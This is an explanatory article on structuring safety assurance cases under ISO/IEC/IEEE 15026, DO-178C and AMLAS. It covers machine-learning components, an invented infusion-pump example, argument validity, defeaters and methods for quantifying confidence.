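# ISO/IEC 15026, DO-178C and AMLAS: breaking safety objectives into verifiable claims, and applying them to machine-learning components

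## What an assurance case is, and how the three documents differ

An assurance case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Developers write one so that somebody else, typically a regulator or a customer, can check the reasoning for flaws before people depend on the system. Most of the difficulty lies in breaking a broad goal into statements small enough to check and showing that together they establish that the goal is met.

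ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is an international standard on the structure of assurance cases. DO-178C sets out what makers of airborne software must show to get it approved. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is guidance from the University of York for components whose behaviour comes from machine learning (ML). ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 and AMLAS both deal directly with assurance cases, but DO-178C does not require one.

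### Hazards, requirements and claims

A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm under certain conditions in its surroundings. For example, an automated car that has failed to detect a pedestrian at a crossing is in a hazardous state, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether the pedestrian steps out. Part 1 of the international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), uses the wider term "dangerous condition" to cover security breaches and other losses as well. It defines risk as a combination of the severity of the harm and its likelihood.

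A safety requirement states what a system, or part of it, must do to keep the risk from a hazard tolerable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from automated driving: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The requirement deliberately names no technology, because the need is the same whatever kind of detector the developers build. It also does not specify how near to the crossing counts as "close" or how accurate a position must be to count as "correct", and someone has to decide both before the component can be tested.

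Part 1 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, so assurance applies to a particular statement, not to the system in general. The confidence can be that the system as specified meets real needs or that the system as built meets its specification. Tests against a specification mainly support the second kind of confidence. Software can pass every such test and still be dangerous because the specification left out a situation that arises in flight.

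The standard's definition of an assurance case requires an argument that is both "convincing" and "sound". "Sound" here means, as in logic, that the conclusion follows from the premises and the premises are all true. A reviewer can be convinced by an argument with a false premise, and we can directly observe only whether the reviewer is convinced, not whether the argument is sound.

Nobody can test the statement "the aircraft is safe" as it stands, because it gives no defined situation or expected result. A claim in the sense of Part 1 may specify the property to measure, the value required, the conditions and the duration, but this statement specifies none of them. It also includes a social judgement. To call an aircraft safe is to call its remaining risk tolerable, and ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk as the level that is accepted in a given context on the current values of society, which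 no instrument measures. Harm occurs only when the system's state and surroundings combine in an unlucky way, so a test programme of any practical size will miss most of the combinations that matter, and people need the answer before the aircraft carries passengers.

So engineers work downwards from the goal. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this process for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach to land. The developers carried out a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail and how bad each failure would be, and a fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to the component faults that could cause it. They arrived at a maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach for the runway detector, over the conditions in which it is to operate. That target is still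 hard to demonstrate, but it specifies a component, an event, a limit and a set of conditions, so people who disagree about whether the detector meets it can at least agree on what the claim is.

### Who publishes the documents, and what force they have

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 comes from a joint committee of two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), working with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). It has four parts:

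- Part 1 gives vocabulary and concepts. The current edition dates from December 2025, runs to 24 pages and replaces one of 2019.
- Part 2, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), gives the structure of an assurance case in about 21 pages. It replaces an edition of 2011 that appeared as plain ISO/IEC 15026-2, which is why the older name is still in use.
- Part 3 deals with integrity levels, which are grades of required confidence tied to risk.
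- Part 4 gives guidance on assurance work across the life of a system.

The standard is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes it binding. Part 2 specifies the parts that an assurance case must have and how they connect, for any property of any system, but leaves the choice of notation open. It expressly places no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a weak argument based on poor evidence can conform to Part 2 if it has the required structure.

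DO-178C has far more practical force. RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards through committees, published the first version in 1981 and the current one in 2011, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issued the equivalent ED-12C in January 2012. Neither organisation is a regulator, so the document's standing comes from the authorities that recognise it.

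In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which recognizes DO-178C in advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular treats DO-178C as an acceptable means, though not the only one, of showing compliance with the airworthiness regulations. The circular is not a regulation, and its use is optional. An applicant who uses it must follow it in all applicable respects, and one who chooses another method must persuade the authority to accept that method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes nearly the same position in its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which requires that an alternative give an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA approve it for the product in question.

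According to the FAA circular, DO-178C contains three kinds of guidance: objectives for the processes of the software life cycle, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been satisfied. The applicant must satisfy every objective for the level assigned to the software. The applicant submits plans, records and results against a list of objectives that a committee set in advance, but does not have to produce an assurance case or write out the argument that meeting those objectives makes the software acceptable.

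RTCA has published supplements that adapt DO-178C to model-based development (DO-331), object-oriented programming (DO-332) and formal methods, or mathematical proof about software (DO-333). Machine learning has no such supplement. The next one in preparation, DO-395, covers commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software, and FAA (2026) lists it alongside a planned successor circular, AC 20-115E.

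AMLAS is a guidance document rather than a formal standard. Six researchers at the University of York issued version 1, which runs to about 55 pages, in February 2021. The material is "provided as guidance only", and the researchers accept no responsibility for loss arising from its use. It marks required elements with the word "shall", as standards do, so it could easily be mistaken for one. AMLAS sets out a six-stage process and argument patterns (reusable arguments with blanks to fill in) for building a safety case for an ML component, which here means a trained model, such as a neural network, plus the hardware and software on which it runs.

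AMLAS covers only the ML component. The safety requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable level of risk, have to come from elsewhere, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using AMLAS without the standards that govern the rest of the system. They concentrate on off-line supervised learning, in which training ends before the system goes into service, because they considered it the main use of ML in autonomous systems at the time. They suggest that parts of the guidance may also be useful for other kinds of learning.

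Uptake is harder to judge. York's web page on the method, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describes worldwide use in fields from healthcare to transport and mentions references in new standards, but this is a developer's description of its own product. (The page gives 2022 as the launch year, although the AMLAS document is dated 2021.) Readers can independently examine three papers that the page points to, which contain worked examples on satellite wildfire detection, emergency braking for pedestrians and sepsis treatment.

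AMLAS and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 are fairly easy to use together. AMLAS presents its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used diagram notation for assurance cases, and an annex in Part 2 of the standard maps its terms to GSN's. DO-178C is less compatible with them because its objectives assume that what the software should do was written down before the code was, and a trained model is not developed that way.

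### Supervised learning and the operational design domain

In supervised learning, instead of writing the rule that turns an input into an output, people collect examples and label each one with the right answer, and a training procedure fits a mathematical function to them. For the runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, outside annotators followed precise instructions to mark the visible edges of the runway in each image, and a random sample from each batch was checked for quality. The function, called the model, contains many adjustable values called weights. Training repeatedly runs a few examples through the model (four images at a time for the runway detector), measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training to test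 the model. The score on this held-out test data estimates generalisation, meaning how well the model will do on new inputs. The estimate is fair only if the test data resemble the inputs the system will receive in service.

The runway detector's developers deliberately accept some overfitting, which is normally a concern because a model that matches its training examples too closely does worse on new ones. They call it healthy because they want the training data to include every runway that the aircraft will encounter in operation. The model must still handle unfamiliar light or weather, but not an unfamiliar runway. This is possible only because someone can list the runways beforehand.

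Such a list is part of an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system has to work. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, give an unusually concrete one. Their system detects and classifies airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and they turned its operating conditions into a list of what the image sets had to contain:

| Condition | Values |
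|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston Logan, San Diego |
| Weather | fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
| Distance to the sign | 10 to 16 metres, in three bands |
| Height of the camera above ground | 1.0 to 1.9 metres, in three bands |
| Sideways offset from the sign's centre line | 0 to 2 metres, in three bands |

The list does not include night or a sign 30 metres away. The developers' evidence about the network within these limits does not show how it behaves outside them.

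An ODD can involve more than weather and distance. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria for the unit, which shift with demand and capacity. A model can therefore end up outside its ODD because the unit has filled up, even if neither the model nor the disease has changed.

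### A written rule and a trained network

Suppose an altitude alert must sound a tone whenever the aircraft is more than 300 feet from the altitude the crew selected. The code for this takes a few lines. A reviewer can read each line against the requirement and state its purpose. The reviewer can also check that both altitudes are in feet, ask what happens at exactly 300 feet or when the altimeter sends no value, and write a test for each case.

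One of the two networks in the runway sign system has a core of 50 layers. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading its weights, since no single weight corresponds to a statement such as "this sign marks a holding position". Engineers can instead test the network on sample inputs. Dmitriev and colleagues did so and report an average detection precision of 100% on the test images, where precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct. However, the images came from a flight simulator, and the conditions in the table give 1,296 combinations, each of which could produce any number of different images. Engineers can also use mathematical analysis to prove, for example, that no change below a set size to a particular image will alter the network's answer. Such a proof covers every input within that small region, including untested ones, but someone has to choose the image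 first.

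## How ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 structures a claim and its support

All four parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 are in force. Part 1 dates from 2025 and Part 2 from 2022. Part 3, on integrity levels, reached its third edition in October 2023 and is meant both for organisations that define such levels and for developers who have to meet them. Part 4, on assurance across the life cycle, dates from May 2021. Its guidance builds on two general standards for life-cycle processes, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems and 12207 for software. Part 4 has been marked for revision in its catalogue entry since August 2025.

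Part 2 takes its definition of a claim from entry 3.1.4 of the 2019 vocabulary. In the current ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, published in 2025, entry 3.1.4 defines an assurance case report instead, and the definition of a claim has moved to 3.1.10.

### What a claim can contain

Besides a value, a duration and conditions, a claim can set a limit on how uncertain it is that the value stays within its range. Part 2 gives five example claims, which ISO/IEC/IEEE classify as follows:

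| Claim | What it illustrates |
|---|---|
| A memory board has fewer than 10⁻³ failures per year | A limit on the value of a property |
| An authentication certificate is valid until 31 December 2020 | A limit on duration |
| The probability that a specific hazard occurs in a year is below 10⁻³ | Uncertainty related to conditions |
| Tests cover 99% of the code, and the supplier reviews the correctness of the other 1% | A limit on uncertainty |
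| A safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed | No classification given |

A claim that includes a probability is still either true or false. For example, the probability of the hazard is either below 10⁻³ or not, even if nobody can find out which.

The last two examples are poor ones to copy. The fourth states how much of the code the tests exercised and who looks at the rest, but it does not quantify the remaining doubt about whether the code is correct. The fifth states only that the panel holds an opinion, so it can be true even if the panel is wrong about the hazards.

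### The record and its fields

Part 2 describes an assurance case as a record, in the programmer's sense of a bundle of named fields. It has three:

- The main field holds a supported claim, which is the top-level claim together with everything beneath it.
- The evidence field holds a set of evidence items.
- The report field holds a narrative introduction.

Two definitions determine what the main field can contain. A supported claim consists of a claim, an argument for it and a list of contexts, which may be empty. An argument may be left undeveloped. Otherwise, it consists of a list of contexts and either an inference with the supported claims it starts from or a reference to an evidence item. Because each definition uses the other, supported claims can be nested to any depth, and every branch ends in either evidence or an undeveloped argument.

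The definitions also restrict how an author can attach evidence. An argument contains one reference to one evidence item, and an inference starts only from claims. If a claim depends on both a test report and a record of use in the field, the author has to write a subclaim for each document and then an inference that joins the two subclaims. This takes more work than listing both documents under the claim, but it forces the author to state what each document is supposed to establish.

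An **inference** is a reasoning step that derives a claim from other claims in a given context. It can be a general rule of logic or a step that makes sense only for the system in question. The author may justify the inference in a context but does not have to. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 also allows "obvious inferences", where the author expects readers to agree that the conclusion follows.

A **context** is a list that can contain definitions of terms, references to documents about the system, and basic assumptions, which are claims accepted without argument for the purposes of the case. For example, it could define the tolerable frequency of each hazard. A context attached to a supported claim applies to that claim and to the argument below it, but a context attached to the argument does not apply to the claim above. Any term used in the claim therefore needs to be defined in a context attached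 to the claim.

Part 2 also requires a mechanism to help ensure that each identifier is unambiguously defined, is a declared parameter or is a generally accepted term. The pedestrian requirement in AMLAS does not define "close to the crossing", so it would need more work before it could serve as a claim under Part 2, unless a reviewer agreed that "close" is a generally accepted term.

An evidence item has four fields: the artefact, the scope in which the evidence applies, its uncertainty, and the assumptions behind it. The artefact can be a test report, design description, contract, law, scientific paper or training manual. Uncertainty includes the accuracy of a measurement and the credibility of its source. A PDF containing only test results provides the artefact, but someone still has to write down the scope, uncertainty and assumptions.

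An **undeveloped argument** is a placeholder that the author will later replace with an actual argument. It lets a team work on one branch while marking another as unfinished. A supported claim with a placeholder anywhere below it is incomplete, and so is an assurance case whose main field contains one.

The narrative introduction in the report field describes the system, its environment and its life cycle, and gives the top-level claim with a discussion of uncertainty. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) adopted Part 2 without technical change in 2024. JSA's *システム及びソフトウェア技術* lists the rest of the contents: changes since the previous version of the system and changes planned for the next, a mapping from the case to the structure in Part 2, and records showing that the case meets the standard's requirements. The mapping lets a company keep its existing diagrams and show how each element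 corresponds to a field. Where a claim does not mention uncertainty, the mapping can add a statement that the uncertainty is negligible. This is convenient for claims about things like the number of valves in a machine, but it also makes it easy to avoid a difficult estimate.

### What changed from the 2011 edition

The abstract of the 2011 edition describes an assurance case as an argument that connects a top-level claim, or set of claims, "through multiple levels of subordinate claims" to evidence and explicit assumptions. ISO/IEC/IEEE withdrew that edition on 7 November 2022, but its description is easier to understand than the current one and is still a fair summary of most assurance cases.

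The 2022 edition replaces the levels with the two definitions that refer to each other, so a subclaim has the same form as the top claim. A supplier can write a complete supported claim for a braking unit, and the vehicle maker can insert it unchanged under a larger claim, provided the contexts agree. The 2011 abstract places assumptions beside evidence at the bottom of the argument. The 2022 edition puts them in a context or in a field of an evidence item, which ties each assumption to the step or document that depends on it.

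The stated purpose of the requirements also changed. The 2011 edition set minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case without requiring particular terminology, while the 2022 edition sets requirements for the terminology of the structure. Neither edition specifies the notation or the quality of the contents.

### The same structure in GSN, CAE and SACM

Few engineers write assurance cases in the vocabulary of Part 2. Many use notations such as GSN or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the Object Management Group (OMG), defines data types for storing a case in software, so that tools for different notations can exchange their contents. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft annex to SACM version 2.3, refers readers to translations from GSN and CAE.

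The annex that maps Part 2's terms to GSN's also covers CAE and SACM. In the main the terms correspond like this:

| Part 2 | GSN | CAE | SACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | Claim |
| Inference | Strategy | Argument | ArgumentReasoning |
| Supported claim | A goal and everything beneath it | No equivalent | ArgumentPackage |
| Context | Context, assumption or justification | No equivalent | ArtifactReference, or a Claim marked "assumed" or "axiomatic" |
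| Evidence item | No symbol | No symbol | Artifact |
| Reference to an evidence item | Solution | Evidence | ArtifactReference |

The word "argument" causes the most confusion. In CAE it means only the reasoning step, which Part 2 calls an inference. In Part 2 it means the reasoning step together with all the claims and evidence references below it. If two engineers both say they have "reviewed the argument", one may have checked a single reasoning step while the other checked everything below it too.

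The correspondence is only partial. GSN has modules and parameters that Part 2 has no terms for, and the comparison covers only GSN's core notation. JSA inserted "some of" into the sentence on how many Part 2 terms have a GSN counterpart and noted that the international standard contained an error, so the English text evidently overstated the match.

A strategy is optional in GSN. Under Part 2, drawing a goal directly above its subgoals means that the step between them is obvious. But authors may well leave out the strategy to keep the diagram tidy, without considering whether readers would find the step obvious.

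### A worked case: an infusion pump

The standard includes a worked example of an assurance case for an unspecified "control system X". Two claims support the top claim that X is acceptably safe to operate. The first is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard, and it is supported by a claim for each of three hazards. A formal verification report backs the claim that hazard H1 has been eliminated. A fault tree analysis backs the claims that H2 occurs fewer than 10⁻⁶ times a year and H3 fewer than 10⁻³. The second supporting claim is that the developers built the software to a suitable integrity level. The standard leaves the argument for this claim undeveloped, so the example is an incomplete assurance case.

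The following case uses the same structure for an infusion pump, a machine that delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. The pump and all the figures are invented. The manufacturer wants to show that the pump does not exceed the dose that the clinician has set. Two of those words need definitions, so the case begins with contexts:

- X1 defines the "set dose" as the largest volume that the clinician has programmed for any 60 minutes. The pump "exceeds" it by delivering more than 105% of that volume in 60 minutes.
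- X2 defines "ward use" as operation between 15 and 30 °C with the manufacturer's own tubing.
- X3 is an assumption: the pump can exceed the set dose only because the software commands too high a rate, the motor runs faster than commanded, or the drug runs through the tube under gravity ("free flow"). It refers to the hazard analysis in which engineers identified these causes.

The main field then contains four supported claims:

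| Label | Claim | Argument | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC1 | In ward use, for five years after delivery, the probability that the pump exceeds the set dose in any given hour of infusion is below 10⁻⁶ | Inference from SC2, SC3 and SC4, in context X3 | X1, X2 |
| SC2 | The software never commands a rate that would exceed the set dose | Reference to evidence item E1 | None |
| SC3 | The probability that the motor overruns its command and exceeds the set dose in a given hour is below 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Reference to evidence item E2 | None |
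| SC4 | The probability that free flow exceeds the set dose in a given hour is below 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Undeveloped | None |

SC1 limits a value (105% of the set volume), a duration (five years), the conditions (ward use) and the uncertainty (10⁻⁶ per hour). The inference that supports it is that if every overdose has at least one of the three causes, the probability of an overdose is no greater than the sum of the causes' probabilities. SC2 contributes zero, so the sum is below 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is slightly less than the limit of 10⁻⁶.

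The two evidence items are as follows:

| Field | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Report of a mathematical proof about the dose-limiting code | Fault tree analysis of the motor and its speed monitor, with a result of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Scope | Software version 2.1, all inputs within their specified ranges | Hardware revision B, ward use, first five years |
| Uncertainty | The proof tool may contain a fault | The result may be wrong by a factor of two, because the component failure rates come from suppliers |
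| Assumptions | The compiler translates the code correctly | The motor driver and the speed monitor fail independently |

Doubling the result of the fault tree gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, still below the limit in SC3. If the motor driver and the monitor share a power supply that can disable both, the independence assumption is false and the figure is invalid. A reviewer can find that problem quickly because the assumption has its own field. The evidence field also contains the hazard analysis that X3 refers to, although no claim rests directly on that analysis. The standard's example includes its hazard report in the same way.

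SC4 has no support yet. Suppose the manufacturer is redesigning the clamp that closes the tube when someone opens the pump door, and will test it later. The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is then only a target, chosen to make the arithmetic for SC1 work. Under Part 2, this missing support makes SC4, SC1 and the whole case incomplete.

Software may not show the gap so clearly. For translating a case into SACM, the annex to Part 2 advises marking a claim "needsSupport" if there is an undeveloped argument anywhere in its support, so SC1 would get this mark. *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), instead gives the mark to a goal that is itself undeveloped, and marks a goal with developed support "asserted". Under those rules, a tool would show the pump's top claim as asserted even though the free-flow branch beneath it was empty.

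Changes to the pump can invalidate parts of the case. E1 does not cover version 2.2 of the software, so SC2 loses its support until engineers repeat or extend the proof. If a hospital buys cheaper tubing, the pump falls outside X2. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 notes that the limits of an assurance case appear in operating guidance and staff training, and here the manual would have to specify which tubing to use. The standard also advises developers to start the case at the earliest stage of a system's life and maintain it through the final stage, adding new evidence from the field as it arrives.

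### Choosing the top claim and judging the contents

Part 2 leaves the choice of top-level claim open. The claim can come from stakeholder requirements or an approval authority, or the developers can choose it for their own reasons. If a nurse types 50 millilitres into the pump instead of 5, the pump delivers ten times the prescribed dose, but SC1 remains true because the pump has not exceeded the dose the nurse set. A case for SC1 could conform to the standard, and so could a case for the claim that patients do not receive more than the prescribed dose, but the second case would also need subclaims about the keypad, the on-screen warnings and staff training.

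The overview in Part 2 gives sensible advice on quality. Confidence needs to be in proportion to the risk reduction required, a subject it leaves to Part 3, and people should assess a claim's truth in a balanced way that brings out as much uncertainty as they can consider. Because this is only advice, readers decide for themselves whether the evidence is sufficient.

A careless manufacturer could exploit this. Its top claim might be that the safety panel considers all the pump's hazards appropriately managed, which follows the standard's fifth example. The only evidence would be the minutes of the panel's meeting, recorded with all pumps as its scope, negligible uncertainty and no assumptions. Once the manufacturer adds a narrative introduction, every field is filled and no argument is undeveloped. This case is therefore complete under the definitions in Part 2, unlike the one that openly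 marks its missing evidence on free flow.

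## When a set of subclaims is enough to support a claim

The careless pump manufacturer's assurance case was complete but gave nobody a reason to trust the pump, so a reviewer needs a stricter test than completeness. The definition of an assurance case in Part 2 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 requires the argument to be sound. For decomposition, the relevant part of soundness is validity, which means that the conclusion follows from the premises. A set of subclaims is therefore enough if the parent claim must be true whenever all the subclaims are true.

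### The hazard argument

Many safety cases contain some version of this argument:

1. The hazard list contains every hazard of the system.
2. The developers have controlled each hazard on the list.
3. Therefore, the system is safe.

If "safe" means that every hazard is under control, the argument is valid. Engineers can check the second premise, that every listed hazard is under control, with a test or an analysis for each hazard. The first premise, that the list is complete, is harder to check because it concerns hazards that are not on the list. The developers can show that they used a recognised method, involved experienced people and searched the accident records of similar systems, but the list could still omit a hazard that later kills someone. This evidence can make the first premise more credible but cannot prove it. If the first premise is false, controlling every listed hazard does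 not establish that the system is safe.

In the infusion pump case, SC2, SC3 and SC4 could all be true and SC1 still false, because context X3 assumes that only the software, the motor or free flow can cause an overdose. If a kinked tube held the drug back under pressure and then released it in a surge, the patient could receive an overdose even though the software commanded the right rate, the motor ran as commanded and there was no free flow.

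In the standard's own example, the developers of control system X claim to have dealt with every *identified* hazard. The word "identified" makes this easier to support than a claim about every hazard, and the fewer hazards the developers identify, the easier it gets. But the claim does not entail that X is acceptably safe unless the list of identified hazards is complete.

### Deductive and inductive steps

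A step from subclaims to a parent claim is deductive if the subclaims entail the claim, and inductive if they support it strongly but it could still be false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", though they observe that practitioners often use inductive steps. Their paper, *Assurance 2.0*, shares its name with their stricter way of writing assurance cases.

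A side-claim is an extra premise that states what else must be true for a set of subclaims to support a claim. For an argument over a list of hazards, the side-claim must state that the list is complete and that a claim which is true of each item is also true of the whole. The second condition can be false even when the list is complete. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a system with two hazards. Besides a subclaim for each hazard, the developers need a third for when both occur together, and they may need a fourth for when a hazard recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence.

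Part 2 lets the pump's manufacturer state X3 as an assumption in a context, without supporting it. In Assurance 2.0, X3 would be a side-claim, and the manufacturer would have to support it with evidence from the hazard analysis. A reviewer who thought of the kinked tube would then know which claim to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a dummy side-claim while a design is still changing, to show that something is missing. It has no evidence beneath it, so the step is visibly unfinished.

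Making the steps of an argument deductive turns doubt about the reasoning into doubt about the premises. The conclusion is still not certain, because it is only as plausible as the premises.

Eliminative argumentation assumes that most steps in an argument are defeasible, meaning that new information could overturn them. Confidence grows as the developers find reasons for doubt and remove them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes two markers that end this process. "Assumed OK" closes a doubt whose answer the argument's author considers obvious, and "Is OK" closes an inference rule that is deductive and so leaves nothing to challenge.

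The two positions are closer than they sound, because both sides doubt whether the hazard list is complete. An inductive author writes "the three hazards are controlled, so the pump is probably safe", while a deductive author adds "and there are no others" and has to defend it. The deductive version seems better for review, since a written claim is harder to overlook than a missing one, but authors can start adding "there are no others" to every step without much thought. Taken literally, the definition in Part 2 favours the deductive side, since a sound argument must be valid. But ISO/IEC/IEEE also list the validity of an inference among the things a reader may be uncertain about, alongside the relevance of the context and the trustworthiness of the evidence.

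### The CAE building blocks

To make deductive steps easier to write, Bloomfield and Rushby restrict authors to five kinds of step, called CAE blocks after the notation. Each is a rule for replacing or splitting a claim and has a place for a side-claim.

| Block | What it does | Example from the infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Does not overdose" becomes "does not deliver more than 105% of the programmed volume in 60 minutes" |
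| Decomposition | Splits a claim over parts, hazards or operating conditions | One subclaim each for software, motor and free flow |
| Calculation | Works out a value in the parent claim from values in the subclaims | The three probabilities add up to less than 10⁻⁶ |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a related thing | A proof about the source code supports a claim about the running program, if the compiler is correct |
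| Evidence incorporation | Links an item of evidence to a claim about what it shows | The fault tree analysis gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |

They have since added a sixth block, which derives a claim from the negation of another.

The blocks also stop an author from doing two things in one step. In an example from the 2020 paper, an analyst first goes straight from a test report to the claim that a system is reliable. The blocks require an intermediate claim, "passed N tests", and then a substitution with a side-claim that the statistical model of testing applies. Once written down, the intermediate claim is obviously weak, because almost any system eventually passes N tests if nobody counts the failures in between. The analyst changes it to N successive failure-free demands, with no other failures.

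That weakness illustrates a general requirement on evidence, which is that it should be much more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. One measure of this, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for counterevidence. Suppose the pump manufacturer's safety panel approves 95% of safe pumps and 90% of unsafe ones. Its approval then scores 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting real numbers into the formula. They think that asking the question informally, with answers such as "low" or "high", brings most of the benefit.

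### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an assurance case. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the support for a claim is inadequate, and a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. A power supply shared by the pump's motor driver and speed monitor would undercut SC3, although the motor might still be reliable enough. Repeated motor overruns in trials would rebut SC3.

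Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case only when it is "indefeasible", meaning that the developers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if the developers have examined and consciously accepted them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to AI systems. For each doubt, or "defeater", the team builds an argument about whether it is true and gathers evidence. If the evidence refutes the defeater, the team can drop it; otherwise, the team has to change the main argument or the system. New threats can appear after deployment, so teams also need a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

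There is less agreement on how to look for defeaters. Gohar (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, calls the search unstructured and sorts defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories, which reviewers could use as a checklist. *Defeater Cards* (2026) addresses the risk that authors include "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look well tested when it is not. It proposes a written record of why each defeater was raised or dismissed, the assumptions behind that judgement and the defeater's potential impact on the argument. The record matters most for dismissed defeaters, because it lets a reviewer check whether the reason for dismissal was sound.

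A record of this kind helps only with defeaters that somebody has thought of. Proving that it includes every serious defeater is as hard as proving that a hazard list is complete.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose ten subclaims together entail a parent claim, and each has a 1% chance of being false. The parent can be false only if at least one subclaim is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the ten chances:

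P(parent false) ≤ 10 × 0.01 = 10%

If ten subclaims each have a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false reaches 10% only if no two can be false together. It is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if the subclaims are independent, and 1% if they are always all true or all false. These figures are upper limits on the chance that the parent claim is false, because the parent may be true even when a subclaim is false.

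The limits quickly become useless as a case grows. With 100 independent subclaims at 1% doubt each, the chance that at least one is false is about 63%. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations, but by 2025 they had stopped recommending them for general use because the calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the shape of the argument. They now choose the formula according to why the claim was split.

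One reason to split a claim is to combine two kinds of evidence for it. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is the product of 5% and 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. The formula then multiplies this by confidence in the side-claim that the methods are independent and adequate. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%. This is odd, because testing alone gave 95% and a second analysis cannot have made the code worse. For methods that may overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby also give a cautious lower limit, the larger of the two confidences, which is 95% here.

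Another reason is to divide a problem into separate parts. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30% from hazard 2 alone and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

and 99% confidence in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete brings it to 89.6%. The 90.5% is easy to misread. It treats the parts as alternatives, only one of which matters in any given scenario. If a regulator wants to know the chance that all three subclaims are true, and they are independent, the answer is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 68%.

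### Do calculated confidence figures mean anything?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve earlier methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which link uncertain statements by conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which keep "no evidence" separate from "evidence against". The last used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway used the inventors' own examples where they could, changed the inputs and looked for implausible results. They found such results for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the others had no worked example to reproduce, and the example for the third was not suited to this test. Bloomfield and Rushby overstated the findings when they wrote in 2020 that all twelve had failed.

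Two of the tests bear directly on the hazard argument:

- **A weak subclaim among strong ones.** In an argument over 21 hazards, one method rated the support for the top claim at 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, and the rating fell only to 0.765. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into a single entry, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the rating dropped to 0.079.
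- **An incomplete hazard list.** Another method started with 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete and gave about 89% confidence that the system was safe. Cutting the 85% to 0.1% lowered the second figure only to 86%. The method gave almost no weight to the premise on which the argument depends.

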